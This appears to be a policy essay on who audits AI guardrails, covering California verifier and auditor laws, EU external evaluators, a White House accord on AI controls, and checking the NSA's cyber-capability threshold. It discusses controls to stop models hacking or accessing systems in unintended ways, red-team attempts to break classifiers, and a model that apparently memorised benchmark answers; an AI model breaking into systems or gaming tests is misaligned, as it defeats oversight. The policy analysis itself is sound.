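Organizations that apply to be verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods, so one might spend a month attacking a model's guardrails while another reads documents. Each verifier must send the state a yearly summary of its methods, which should at least show these differences. A verifier may accept payment from the developer it assesses, at market rates, if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

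A developer might hire a verifier mainly to protect itself in court. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the fact that an audit took place under one of the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers an incentive to have an audit and to look for the verifier with the easiest methods. The agency can suspend or remove a verifier for conflicts of interest or poor work, so much depends on its willingness to do so.

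The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law must register first. Auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, and the public can report misconduct. A California Assembly committee noted that an earlier version neither required audits nor prescribed how to conduct them.

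AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the evidence or access. This would be useful for guardrails because if a developer let an auditor read about its classifier but not test it, the report would have to disclose that. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rule by following their own professional standards, which might produce less detail about access. The report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't require the developer to publish anything.

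### The EU's external evaluators

The EU code of practice comes closest to having outsiders test guardrails directly. Before releasing a model, companies that have signed the code must generally bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that already meets the code's conditions, or if they have searched and found nobody suitable.

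After release, the code's monitoring rules give evaluators access to both the ordinary product and the version with the fewest guardrails. An evaluator could therefore check the cyberattack claim properly by measuring what the less guarded model can do, trying to get the same help from the public product, and reporting how much of that capability users can still reach. The main weakness is that the developer chooses the evaluators and decides whether it has searched hard enough for them. The second exception, for developers that can't find evaluators, is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but developers could use it as an excuse. The AI Office can reduce that risk by using its power to run its own evaluations.

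Vietnam's AI law also relies on independent testing. According to Cooley, high-risk systems must be tested before deployment and again after significant changes. Retesting would help when a company replaces a classifier.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its wording. Each company commits to four layers of control:

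1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, during training and after deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. They should also keep the models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
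4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord's structure is sensible and familiar from banking. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* summarises the principle as management not being the only judge of whether its own controls work. But Mondaq also points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", doesn't name the auditors or set a technical standard for them, puts no agency in charge and imposes no penalties.

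The accord doesn't mention refusals, jailbreaks or people who misuse a model. Its most specific aim is to stop the models themselves from breaking into systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this aim to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A company could include its cyber classifier among the controls that the auditor assesses, but it could also leave the classifier out and still keep its promise.

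The phrase "as intended" also lets the company set the standard. If a developer intends its classifier to block 80% of malicious requests and it blocks 80%, it is operating as intended. The auditor's report would inform only someone who knew what the company had intended, and under the accord, that report goes to the board rather than to the government or the public.

On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and announced deadlines, CNA reported. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement that Reuters quoted, a board committee "will aim to" meet by then to review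 compliance, a softer promise than the one about the auditor.

The auditor should therefore start a month before the standards are due. That could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards clear enough to test. But an auditor who helps write them would later be checking some of their own work, which AB 1405 will forbid for covered audits in California. The board committee may also have little to review in January, since the auditor could have had only a few weeks to work and the standards might be only days old.

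The accord may matter more as preparation for later rules. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins, and the accord's auditors could conduct one. The signatories conceded that it may eventually make sense to write the steps into law, and the FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, includes independent evaluation. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. Crowell & Moring warned that this could raise antitrust concerns, as plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

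### Who checks the NSA?

A government's own findings need checking too. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the classified threshold of cyber capability and then decides which models exceed it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that combining these roles weakens the framework's credibility because no outside experts can catch mistakes.

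The NSA could easily overestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the answers to a public test of exploit writing. If the same happened with the NSA's benchmark, a model could exceed the threshold without being able to attack anything new. The NSA would declare it covered, and the developer might never find out why. Outsiders can't check the voluntary framework for such problems either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

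The order has the NSA's director consult three other officials, but all of them work for the same president and none is an outside assessor. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so its staff could have reasons to want early access to the best hacking models, and a lower threshold would cover more of those models. There is no public evidence that this has influenced the threshold, though there probably wouldn't be any, because the threshold is secret.

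Liu proposes that the Department of Defense designate some federally funded research and development centers, which work for government agencies under long-term agreements, as third-party assessors. Her candidates are centers run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. They have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services after an outside assessor's review. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

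The proposal deals well with dependence on developers but less well with dependence on the government. Liu counts the centers' existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage. But the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, and a center that gets much of its work from that department may be reluctant to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. Congress could make the centers more independent by having them send their assessments to its intelligence committees as well as to the NSA.

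There are reasonable arguments for keeping the work inside government. NSA staff know which attacks foreign hackers use and which defences hold, and much of that knowledge is classified. Each additional organisation that sees the benchmark could leak it. An outside review also takes time, and the government has only up to 30 days with each model. If the NSA makes a bad decision, Congress knows whom to question, whereas an agency that relied on an assessor could blame the assessor. Representative Gottheimer similarly argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances, although this applies less to centers that already do classified work.

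These arguments support letting the NSA run the tests, but not letting it be the only body that examines them. An assessor could review the benchmark once or twice a year, outside any developer's 30-day window, and rerun a sample of past tests to see whether it gets the same results. This would not delay any release, and only a few more people would need to see the questions. Cleared staff at another agency could also do this if Congress funded them.

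Neither the NSA nor the proposed assessors would verify guardrails under the order's current terms, because the order's threshold concerns only cyber capability. To check the developer's claim about cyberattacks, they would also need the product that customers get, access to its classifiers, and a mandate to try to break those classifiers.
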